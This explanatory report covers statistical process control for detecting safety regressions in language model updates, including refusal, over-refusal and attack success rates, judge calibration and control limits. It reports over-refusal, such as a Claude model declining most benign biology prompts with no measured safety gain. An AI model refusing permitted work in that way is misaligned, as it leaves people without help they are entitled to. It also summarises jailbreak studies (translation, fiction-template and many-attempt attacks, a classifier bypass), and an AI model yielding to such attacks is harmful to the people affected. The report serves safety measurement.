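# Detecting safety regressions across model updates with statistical process control

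## Model updates, safety metrics and statistical process control

Statistical process control is a family of methods for monitoring a repeated process and deciding when a change in its measurements reflects a change in the process itself. Factories have used it since the 1920s. In AI, the process is a deployed language model together with the software around it, and the measurements are how often the system declines harmful requests, how often it declines harmless ones, and how often attacks on it succeed. Developers update these systems often, sometimes every few weeks, and an update meant to improve the tone of replies can also change what the system refuses. A safety regression is a worsening of a safety-relevant behaviour after an update to the model or the software around it.

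Running the same test before and after an update is not enough to detect a safety regression, because test results vary even when nothing has changed. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), researchers have usually reported behavioural measurements without the error analysis needed to tell real change from noise. Statistical process control is one long-established way to do that analysis.

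### What counts as an update

A developer can separately change at least five parts of what users call "the model." The weights are the billions of numbers fixed by training, and the snapshot is whichever set of weights a product name currently points to. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation. External classifiers are smaller models that screen requests and replies, and the serving software runs everything on hardware.

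The most obvious kind of model update is a release of new weights. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes an automated search for successful attacks on four generations of Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models. Attacks succeeded 21.3% of the time against Gemma 1, 19.0% against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4, so a user who upgraded from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 got a model that was easier to attack successfully.

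A developer can also change a model's weights without changing its name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to GPT-5 Instant in October 2025 and to GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, both under the existing name. The October update deliberately changed safety behaviour by training the model to respond differently to people in distress. Programmers can encounter the same practice when they call a model through an alias. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reports that a February 2026 refresh of GPT-5.2 Instant was available to them as "gpt-5.2-chat-latest". Google moves its own "latest" aliases to each new release, with two weeks' notice by email. It also offers "stable" names for models that "usually don't change", so even a stable name may not provide a fixed point of comparison.

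System prompts can matter as much as weights, at least for some models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 36 biology prompts under different system prompts, five times each. Amazon's Nova Pro refused nothing when it had no system prompt or one that vouched for the user as a credentialed researcher. With the same weights, it refused 86.7% of the time when the system prompt told it to decline anything that might plausibly help someone make harmful biological agents, and to refuse when in doubt. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 changed by less than six percentage points across the same system prompts, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. System prompts can also reduce refusals. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), a short system prompt halved Llama-3.3-70B's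 refusal rate on legal material that the model was prone to refuse. Developers do release system prompt changes without new weights. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a new personality for GPT-5.2 Instant as a system prompt update.

The evidence is cleaner for external classifiers because a developer can add one to a finished model and measure the difference. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a Claude model with ordinary safety training, 2% of the time when a classifier screened the requests, and 0.5% of the time when a second classifier also screened the replies. Two later Anthropic products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In August 2026 Anthropic retrained only the biology classifier on Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving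 Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology "fallbacks", cases where the system hands a request to a less capable model, fell by about 85% as a result.

Evaluators most easily overlook the serving software. One common step in serving a model is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. The quantized model often keeps the original's name, a point that *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) makes about model files generally. Even the direction of quantization's effect on safety is hard to predict. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. On 400 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's safety training), Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite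 direction on a different test. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, the 4-bit copy continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original.

Smaller effects come from batching, which means processing several users' requests together. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) held weights, prompts and decoding settings fixed and varied only the batch conditions. Under automated scoring, 0.51% of safety labels changed. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed cases and judged 17 to be real changes in behaviour, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. That estimate comes from three small models and a single reviewer, and Kadadekar considers quantization a larger concern. The study still shows that refusals can change without any change to the model.

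Changes can also be unintentional. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking and accidentally lowered the "Extended" setting as well, which it restored on 4 February. OpenAI reported no effect on safety, but a log of intended updates would not have included the accidental change.

### Three rates, and two directions of failure

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that the system declines. If a tester sends 200 such requests and the system declines 180, the rate is 90%. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that the system declines. A harmless request might ask for help designing a molecule that binds to an ordinary human protein. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that obtain a response judged harmful within a stated number of tries. The definition includes the number of tries because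 more tries make success more likely. An attack that works one time in ten will work at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time.

All three depend on a judge, the person, classifier or model that labels each response as a refusal, safe or harmful. They also measure different things, even where one looks like the opposite of another. In the Gemma study, Gemma 3 failed to refuse 68.7% of the attacks, but only 33.7% of attacks drew a response that was both non-refusing and harmful. The judge therefore counted about half of the non-refusals as not harmful. An earlier version of the paper used the non-refusal rate as its attack success rate, which would have roughly doubled the apparent danger.

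The familiar kind of safety regression is a fall in the refusal rate or a rise in attack success, but a rise in over-refusal is also a regression. Reducing one kind tends to increase the other. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) shows this by adding refusal-promoting signals of increasing strength to a model's internal activity. The model refused more harmful prompts, but also more benign ones. The gap between the two refusal rates was widest at moderate strength and closed as the signal grew, until the model refused nearly everything.

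Released products show the same pattern. Weidener and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of benign biology prompts, while its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6%. Both versions refused every prompt in the most dangerous category, so the added caution produced no measurable safety gain on this test. Weidener and colleagues attribute the refusals to Anthropic's whole "access path", including filters, because an outsider cannot see which part produced them. Anthropic has described a similar tradeoff. After a reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, it trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier also flags benign coding requests more often, but did not say how much more often. Someone tracking only attack success would have missed this increase and recorded the update as an improvement.

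Monitoring therefore requires at least two series, one for harmful prompts and one for harmless ones, and any unexpected rise or fall in either needs an explanation.

### Shewhart's distinction

Walter Shewhart worked at Bell Laboratories in the 1920s, when the company buried amplifiers and other telephone equipment and wanted to dig them up for repairs less often. Its engineers had noticed that when they adjusted a manufacturing process after each defect, the output became more variable and quality fell. In May 1924 Shewhart wrote a memo of about a page, a third of it a diagram, that explained how to tell when an adjustment was warranted.

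He proposed separating two kinds of variation. Common-cause variation is the ordinary noise of an unchanged process, the sum of many small influences that are always present. Special-cause variation has a specific, findable cause, such as a worn part. The diagram was the first control chart. A control chart plots a measured quantity over successive samples, with a centre line at the usual value and control limits on either side, customarily three standard deviations away. Ordinary variation should rarely cross the limits, so a point beyond them is a reason to look for a special cause.

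Language models have a lot of common-cause variation. They usually pick each word partly at random, so the same request can be refused once and answered the next time. The study of criminal-law prompts averaged its rates over three samplings for this reason. Attack tests can be noisier still. The 19.0% for Gemma 2 is the mean of three runs of the attack search on identical weights, and those runs ranged from 9.7% to 30.6%. Even with the randomness switched off, small disturbances change individual answers. Kaya made 8-bit copies of the three chat models, a much gentler rounding than 4-bit, as a comparison in which nothing important should differ. The judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, while the overall rates moved by about a percentage point, which was indistinguishable from zero. A single flip, meaning a prompt whose outcome differs between two versions or two runs,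 is therefore weak evidence of anything.

Practitioners use control charts in two phases. In the first, they collect readings while the process is unchanged, find and remove any special causes, and compute the centre line and limits from the remaining readings, which form the baseline. In the second, they compare each new reading with those fixed limits. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar workflow for deployed models: choosing a score tied to safety or performance, estimating its reference behaviour, then applying a rule that raises an alarm on persistent departures. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) treats the first phase as a precondition for judging any intervention, since without a baseline nobody can tell an effect from noise.

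The first phase is easy for a developer, who can freeze a system and test it repeatedly. An outsider testing through an alias can't be sure that the system stays the same. If the provider swaps the snapshot halfway through, the baseline mixes two systems, and control limits computed from it will probably be too wide.

### The two errors

In an invented example, a developer sends 200 harmful requests to an assistant every Monday and records the refusal rate. The system stays unchanged for ten weeks, and the rates are 91, 89, 92, 88, 90, 93, 87, 91, 90 and 89 per cent. The average is 90 and three standard deviations come to about six points, so the control limits on the chart are near 84 and 96.

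One error is to react to noise. A manager who orders an investigation whenever the rate drops by three points or more in a week would have ordered one in week 4 and another in week 7, when the rate fell from 93 to 87. There was nothing to find either time. Wasting hours is less harmful than what tends to follow. People who are told to find a problem tend to change something, which means making an untested update to a system that was working as usual, the same mistake the Bell engineers had made.

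The opposite error is to miss a real change. Before the test in week 11, the developer edits the system prompt, and the true refusal rate falls to 86%. The next six readings are 87, 85, 88, 86, 85 and 86. All of them lie inside the limits, so a rule that requires one point outside them would give no alarm in those six weeks, although the share of harmful requests that get through has risen by 40%, from 10% to 14%. For a drop of this size, the rule takes between five and six weeks on average to give its first alarm. Taken together, however, the six readings are evidence of a change, because all of them fall below the old centre line, which would happen by chance only about once in 64 times if the process had not changed.

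Limits set at two standard deviations would have flagged week 12, because the lower limit would have been near 86 and the reading was 85. They would also produce more false alarms. If the readings follow a normal curve, an unchanged process crosses two-standard-deviation limits about once in 22 readings, compared with once in 370 at three. With a fixed number of test prompts, moving the limits reduces either missed regressions or false alarms and increases the other. Sending more prompts reduces the noise in the readings, but costs money every week.

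### Control limits and specification limits

Control limits, such as the 84 and 96, come from a process's past variation and describe what it usually does. They don't reflect any opinion about how often the assistant should refuse. Engineers record what is acceptable in separate specification limits, which come from a policy, a contract or a judgement about harm.

A process can be stable and still perform unacceptably. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 biology prompts with an explicitly harmful aim. Their standard, that a well-aligned model should refuse these prompts at least 95% of the time, is a specification limit. Mistral Large 3 refused once in 75 attempts. If it continued at that rate, its control chart would stay just above zero without raising an alarm. A search for a special cause would find nothing, because the system normally performs this poorly. Improving it would require changing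 the system itself, perhaps through new training or an added classifier.

Specifications also change for reasons unrelated to the process. In 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers* described a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic as acceptable. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a successor that refused 0.05% of production queries, and 1.74% would now look poor. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably benign, as a safety margin, and made the margin larger than in any earlier launch. That choice depended on which errors Anthropic was willing to tolerate, and could not have been derived from data on past refusal rates.

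Setting the alarm threshold at the specification limit is a mistake. Suppose company policy requires the assistant in the example to refuse at least 80% of harmful requests, and the team sets its alarm there. The refusal rate could then fall from 90% to 81%, nearly doubling the share of harmful requests that get through, without triggering the alarm.

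## Measuring refusal and attack success consistently

To produce a point on the invented chart, such as the 85% in week 12, the developer picks the test prompts, sets how much randomness the model uses, decides how many responses to collect per prompt, has a judge label the responses, and combines the labels into a rate. Changing any of these steps can move the point even if the assistant stays the same. Some choices add random scatter, which widens the control limits and makes real regressions harder to see. Others shift every later reading in one direction, which looks just like a regression on the chart.

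### Prompts

Two prompt sets labeled "harmful" can measure different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 prompts from an earlier jailbreak study. Models had apparently complied with between 31% and 52% of them without any attack, partly because many of the prompts were innocuous, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one asked for something that clearly violated OpenAI's policy. If an update made a model more willing to give dating advice, the refusal rate on this set would fall even though nobody would be less safe.

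*Toward a safer future* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, introduces a public safety index that avoids this problem by covering only harms that almost everyone condemns. The index pairs harmful requests with harmless ones of the same type. The score depends on how the model is accessed as well as on the prompts. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own endpoints but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. A company that serves an open-weight model behind its own filter therefore can't use the published score as a baseline.

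Every run plotted on a control chart should use the same prompts, sent by the same route. A fixed prompt set develops problems as it ages, but changing the prompts between runs makes it impossible to tell a change in the system from a change in the test.

### Randomness in the responses

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much temperature and seed affect refusals. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word. At zero, the model always picks the most probable one. A seed is the number that starts the random choices, so the same seed should in principle reproduce the same response.

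Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 70,080 responses. A judge model labeled each response as refusal, partial compliance (some information, with caveats) or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, the 20 responses did not all get the same label.

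That figure is easy to misread as the noise in a refusal rate, which is much smaller. A prompt had 20 chances to flip, and the 20 configurations included temperatures that no single test run would mix. Some flips were only between refusal and partial compliance. The share falls as the comparison gets narrower:

| Comparison | Prompts that flip |
|---|---|
| All 20 configurations, three labels | 18–28%, by model |
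| All 20 configurations, partial compliance counted as compliance | 17.8%, average |
| All 20 configurations, partial compliance counted as refusal | 11.4%, average |
| Five seeds at temperature 1 | 13–24%, by model |
| Five seeds at temperature 0 | 5–12%, by model |

Flips in opposite directions also cancel when a tester adds up the labels, as they largely did in Kaya's 8-bit comparison.

The last row of the table is the most surprising, because the seed should make no difference at temperature zero. Larsen attributes the flips to tiny rounding differences that arise when a graphics processor handles many requests at once. Across seeds, Llama gave word-for-word identical responses 73.4% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 only 17.6%. When Llama's text was identical, the judge changed its label in just 0.2% of cases, so most of Llama's flips came from changes in its output.

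Collecting several responses per prompt makes the label more reliable. With 20 responses per prompt, a single response matched the majority label for 92.4% of prompts, three responses matched it for 95.0%, and ten matched it for 97.8%. Larsen recommends collecting at least three.

Temperature can also shift the rate. Llama complied fully with 5.9% of prompts across all settings but only 3.0% at temperature 1. A team that raised the temperature in its test software would have recorded a safety improvement. Larsen suspects that the higher temperature produced less coherent text, which the judge did not count as compliance.

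Subject matter also affects the noise. Copyright requests were by far the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts was that unstable. A test set with many copyright prompts will therefore give a noisier chart than a self-harm test set of the same size.

The study's main limitation is that it tested only models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Large hosted models may be more or less stable. Larsen also used prompts from only one dataset and had no human labels, though a second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, provided a partial check. When Larsen kept only the responses that both judges labelled the same way, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, so up to about a third of the apparent instability may have come from the judging.

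### Why published attack success rates are hard to compare

Attack success rates vary for the same reasons as refusal rates, and for several more. The largest is often the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack was tried 392 times on each prompt and counted as a success if the best response did, while the second was tried only once. The two rates therefore aren't directly comparable, since even a 1% chance of success per try becomes 98% over 392 independent tries.

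Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 prompts mentioned above to Llama 2 7B unchanged, 50 times each at a very high temperature, and counted a success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% in the original study. The judges were not identical and some of the prompts were innocuous, but much of the jailbreak methods' apparent success may have come from repeated attempts.

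*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect with 50 clearly harmful requests. With one response per request and no attack, Llama 2 7B gave no harmful answers. With 100 responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of the requests, according to an automatic judge. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the figure at about 42%.

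The number of attempts also determines which regressions a chart can show. If a model's chance of failing on each try rises from 1% to 2%, a single-try chart would show a one-point change, which noise would probably hide. The chance of at least one failure in 100 tries, however, would jump from 63% to 87%. If the chance per try instead rises from 10% to 20%, the 100-try rate is almost 100% before and after, and only the single-try chart would show the change. A team that keeps every response can compute both rates.

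The choice of attack matters at least as much. Park, Park and colleagues (2026) ran three attacks on the same 60 prompts with the same judge in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*. Against a Mistral model, a multi-turn attack succeeded 5% of the time, an optimised string of characters 57%, and a nested-fiction template 80%. Results also differ between variants of one attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the share of prompts on which at least one tested configuration of an attack succeeded was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the success rate of the best single configuration.

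Many automated attacks use other models to rewrite prompts or pick promising responses. Updating one of these helper models can raise the attack success rate even when the target model hasn't changed.

Finally, studies define success differently. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when they counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when a judge model checked whether the response was specific and convincing. The attack ranked first of eight under the loose definition and last under the strict one. For one of the three target models, they read the 50 responses that a scoring model had picked out and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The study covered three small models and did not repeat the full experiment, so the exact figures are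 uncertain, but repeating it would be unlikely to close a gap of 93 percentage points.

Published attack success rates are rarely comparable unless the studies share prompts, attacks, attempts and judge. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for comparing rates: they must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each estimate must be accurate. A developer can meet the first condition on its own chart by recording every setting and keeping it fixed, but the second depends mostly on the judge.

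### The judge as a measuring instrument

A judge makes two kinds of error, and two numbers describe them. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that it labels harmful. Specificity is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmless. The observed attack success rate mixes correct detections with false ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

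Judge errors inflate low attack success rates and shrink the changes that a control chart is supposed to detect. For example, if 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 96% specificity finds 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags 38 of the other 950. The observed rate is then 8.3%, although the true rate is 5%. If an update doubles the true rate to 10%, the observed rate rises to 12.6%, an increase of only about half.

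If the sensitivity and specificity are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests recovers the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, (0.083 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.96 − 1) gives 0.05, as it should. In practice, a team has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a sample of human-labelled responses, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides confidence intervals that include this uncertainty. In one of its examples, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity needs about 200 human-labelled responses to bring the interval under ten percentage points, even with unlimited automatic labels. That is still too wide to establish the four-point drop in the invented example. A better judge needs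 fewer human labels. With a poor one, the formula's denominator approaches zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable.

The correction also works poorly when failures are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to match similar review comments. The judge's specificity was 96.8%, which means a false positive rate of 3.2%. For any observed rate below 3.2%, the formula gives a negative estimate, which the study replaced with zero. A judge with the same specificity could not have distinguished a true attack success rate of 0.5%, the figure Anthropic reported with both of its classifiers, from zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines the different problem of low sensitivity, in a production judge that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. It concludes that a reading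 of 0% from such a judge puts no upper limit on the true rate.

Responses to attacks are especially hard to judge because the attacks distort them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four widely used safety judges with human labels on these responses. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Another judge had already flagged every response in the study as harmful, which excluded the obvious refusals, so the four judges would probably do better on a complete test run. The study also can't show how many harmful responses that first judge missed. Its finding about false positives still matters for attacks with many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses, assuming independent errors. In one of the study's comparisons,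 an attack that generates many responses and keeps the most harmful-looking one had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest after it.

A judge's errors also depend on which system's responses it labels. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a judge is 80% accurate on each of two systems, and attacks truly succeed against each half the time. Because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each, attacks appear to succeed 60% of the time against one system and 46% against the other. Similarly, judges often labeled Claude 2.1's safe responses harmful because of its distinctive way of declining requests.

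This is the most troublesome property of a judge when monitoring updates, because an update can change the style of a model's responses. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) finds that judges disagree mostly over partial disclaimers, indirect help, and answers that open with a safety warning. If a new version adds more warnings, the judge's error rates may change. A correction based on the old version's error rates would then be wrong, so each major release needs some new human labels.

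### When the judge changes

Larsen's results show that changing the judge can lower the measured refusal rate even when the responses are the same. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the same 35,000 or so responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The Llama judge counted about 87% as refusals and the Claude judge about 80%. Most of the difference came from responses that the Llama judge labelled as refusals and the Claude judge labelled as partial compliance. On the invented chart, which has a centre line at 90% and a lower limit at 84%, switching from the Llama judge to the Claude judge could lower the reading by 6.6 points, to 83.4%. This would trigger an alarm, and the team would start looking for a fault in the assistant even though its behaviour had not changed.

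Rewording a judge's instructions can have a larger effect than changing the judge. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions to a single judge, all with the same definition of harm. For the same set of DeepSeek V3 responses, the measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. For GPT-4.1, the range was only 2.1 points. The results varied most for copyright, where the range reached 39.6 points, and not at all for harassment, where the rate was zero with every version. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which version is right.

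Newer versions of a judge model are not always stricter, so teams cannot plan on a shift in that direction. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how successive versions of three open-weight models scored the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient. The newer Gemma was stricter on a small constructed set, but the difference was uncertain on a larger one. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific rationale for each. Scoring proposals is a different task from detecting harm, but there is no obvious reason for safety judges to be more predictable.

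A judge's behavior can also change without anyone intending it. During the work for *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias in compressed models, a Gemini judge began labelling the same answers differently within a day. The likely cause was the command-line program that connected to the judge, which had updated itself and started adding about 520 tokens before the researchers' instructions.

### Repeatability studies and frozen references

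Factories have the same problem with gauges. Before engineers chart the diameter of a part, they measure the same few parts repeatedly to find out how much the readings vary when the parts don't. A developer can run this kind of repeatability study on an unchanged assistant in three stages:

1. Have the same judge label one stored set of responses several times. Any variation comes from the judge.
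2. Generate new responses to the same prompts and label those. The extra variation comes from the model's randomness.
3. Repeat the whole test on different days. Whatever variation this adds comes from the serving software, the hardware or anything else that differs between runs.

Control limits need to reflect the variation in the third stage, because the weekly readings will contain that variation. The first two stages are useful for deciding where to spend money. If most of the noise comes from the judge, improving the judge will help more than collecting more responses per prompt.

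The same exercise gives a standard for evaluating a replacement judge. Zhang and Yang had each version of the judge score the proposals twice. Some proposals moved in or out of the top 30% even when the version stayed the same, and changing versions added between 12 and 35 percentage points to that turnover. They propose an audit of about 200 calls before a team adopts a new judge. If the new judge's scores have only shifted, the team can recalibrate them. If it ranks items differently, the team should rescore the old items, and if it no longer distinguishes good items from bad ones, the team should not use it.

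A repeatability study describes the judge only at the time of the study. To detect later changes, a team can keep a frozen set of reference responses. People label these responses once, and the current judge relabels them at every run. Because the responses are frozen, a change in the judge's labels must come from the judge or the software around it, not the assistant. If the refusal rate falls while the reference labels stay the same, the judge is probably not responsible. If both change, the team should check the judge before changing the assistant.

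*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested the idea on ratings of answers and summaries by replacing one Gemini judge with another partway through a simulated stream. With 200 references, and one relabelled for every five new items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on the first dataset and 50 of 60 on the second. With 50 references, and one relabelled for every 20 new items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. In a harsher simulated change on the first dataset, the method reacted so slowly with the smaller set that 48 of 60 changes in the judge were misdiagnosed as a decline in the product.

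These were quality scores, and a test with two labels may need a different number of references. The set should include both harmful and harmless responses, because a judge can become stricter on one kind but not the other. It should also include many borderline cases, where judges are most likely to disagree.

Human judges need the same check. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses votes by people who compare answers from two models. Among 18 models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month, and the rise was statistically significant for 17 of them. Someone charting each model separately would have concluded that those 17 models were getting worse. After the researchers subtracted the trend in votes on other unchanged models, the average rise was 0.19 points a month.

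When a team has to change its judge, it should run the old and new judges on the same stored responses and relabel the baseline runs with the new one. It can then recompute the centre line and control limits on a single scale. *QuantiBias* did a smaller version of this. It kept the program's version fixed and rescored a sample of the older answers on the same day as the new ones. Both approaches require keeping the raw responses, because weekly percentages can't be relabelled.

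Frozen references come from past versions of the assistant, so they can't show whether an unchanged judge has trouble with the style of a new one. People therefore still need to label a sample of new responses after a major release. They also need to relabel the references whenever the developer changes its definition of harm, because the original human labels may be out of date.

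## Setting control limits for a safety metric

The control limits of 84% and 96% on the invented refusal chart come from a formula for proportions. Engineers call a chart that uses this formula a p-chart, where p is the share of items that fail an inspection or, here, the share of prompts that get a particular label. The formula assumes that every prompt has the same, independent chance of getting that label. Real test sets don't meet this assumption, so the limits can be several times too wide or much too narrow.

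### The p-chart formula

Suppose a team sends n attack prompts in every run and scores each one 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. If every attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, each score has variance p(1 − p). The variances of independent scores add, so the number of successes has variance n × p(1 − p). Dividing the count by n to get a rate divides the variance by n², so the rate has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between one run's rate and the long-run rate.

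The centre line, p̄, is the total number of successes in the baseline divided by the total number of attempts. The limits are three standard errors away on either side:

control limits = p̄ ± 3 × √(p̄(1 − p̄) / n)

For the refusal chart, with 200 prompts and a centre line at 90%, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points and the limits are 83.6% and 96.4%.

Attack success rates are often much closer to zero. Suppose a team sends 400 attack prompts per run to a system with a baseline success rate of 2%, or eight successes in a typical run. The standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 400), or 0.7 points, so the upper limit is 4.1%. That corresponds to 16.4 successes, so an alarm requires at least 17. The formula puts the lower limit at −0.1%, so the team has to set it to zero, and no reading can fall below that.

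### Average run length and exact limits

The average run length is the mean number of test runs until a chart gives an alarm. If the runs are independent and each has the same probability of an alarm, the average run length is one divided by that probability. When nothing has changed and readings are normally distributed, each reading has a 0.27% chance of falling outside three-sigma limits, so the average run length is 1/0.0027, or about 370 runs. That is about seven years for a team that tests weekly, and less than three weeks for a team that tests 20 builds a day.

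Run lengths vary widely around their average, so a weekly chart with an average run length of 370 still has about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm in its first year.

The same calculation shows how quickly a chart detects a real change. If the attack success rate in the 400-prompt test doubles to 4%, the chance of 17 or more successes is about 43%, and the first alarm takes a little over two runs on average. If the rate rises only to 3%, the first alarm takes about ten runs on average.

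The figure of 370 is only a rough guide for rates near zero. The number of successes can't go below zero but has a long tail above the average, so high counts are more common than a normal curve predicts. *Beta regression control chart for monitoring fractions and proportions* (2018) warns that p-charts are inaccurate for this reason when failures are few. In the 400-prompt example, a normal curve would put 0.135% of readings above the upper limit, but the exact binomial probability of a reading that high (17 or more successes) is 0.34%, about two and a half times as much.

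A team can avoid the approximation by choosing the alarm threshold directly from the binomial distribution:

| Successes that trigger an alarm | False-alarm chance per run | Average run length, unchanged system |
|---|---|---|
| 17 or more | 0.34% | 297 |
| 18 or more | 0.14% | 710 |
| 19 or more | 0.06% | 1,785 |

A threshold of 18 comes closest to the nominal 0.135%. Statistical software often lets users set limits either as a multiple of the standard error or from a chosen false-alarm probability. The SAS manual page *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)*, for example, describes both methods.

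Exact limits also restore a lower limit. An unchanged system with a 2% success rate would produce no successes in only 0.03% of runs, so a reading of zero is worth investigating. The model may have become safer, but it is at least as likely that the attack software has stopped working or that the judge has started labelling everything as a refusal.

Because the threshold has to be a whole number, the false-alarm rate rises and falls as the test size changes. For three-sigma p-charts with a 5% failure rate, *A Study on the Laney p′ Control Chart* (2023) gives average run lengths of 234 runs for samples of 100, 423 for samples of 225, and 279 for samples of 350. A team that adds prompts should therefore recalculate the false-alarm rate, because a larger test can have more false alarms.

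### Running the same prompts every time

The binomial calculation assumes that every prompt has the same chance of success. This is often reasonable in a factory, because each sample contains new parts from the same machine. But a safety test usually uses the same prompts in every run, and their chances of success differ widely. A model may refuse one request every time and another only half the time.

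Write pᵢ for the chance that prompt i succeeds, and suppose the team collects k responses per prompt. If the responses are independent, the variance of the measured rate from one run to the next is

run-to-run variance = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (n² × k)

where Σ means the sum over all n prompts. This can never exceed the binomial variance with the same average rate, because

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = n × p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

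The last term measures how much the prompts differ from each other. The binomial formula includes those differences as noise, but they are the same in every run, so they can't change the reading between runs. Prompts that the model always refuses, or always answers, contribute nothing to the variance.

Suppose that in the 400-prompt test the model always refuses 384 of the prompts and answers each of the other 16 half the time. The average is still eight successes, or 2%. The sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 16 × 0.25 = 4, so the count has a standard deviation of 2, compared with 2.8 under the binomial formula. This lowers the standard error from 0.7 to 0.5 percentage points and the upper limit from 4.1% to 3.5%, or 14 successes.

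If an update makes the model answer all 16 of the unstable prompts every time, the attack success rate doubles to 4% and every run has exactly 16 successes. The binomial chart never gives an alarm, because an alarm requires 17 successes, while the chart with the corrected limits gives one on the first run.

Real models have this mixture of stable and unstable prompts. In Larsen's tests, most prompts got the same label all 20 times, and all the variation came from the rest.

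Test results from Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, make it possible to estimate the size of the error. They sent 472 harmful prompts, each inside a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse, to several open-weight models. They then reran the unchanged models with the prompts in a different order and counted the flips. A prompt flips between two runs with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so half the number of flips is an estimate of Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). For four of the models, this gives:

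| Model | Attack success rate | Flips between two runs | Standard error from flips | Binomial standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 46.6% | 20 | 0.7 points | 2.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 43.6% | 36 | 0.9 points | 2.3 points |
| OLMoE | 24.2% | 21 | 0.7 points | 2.0 points |
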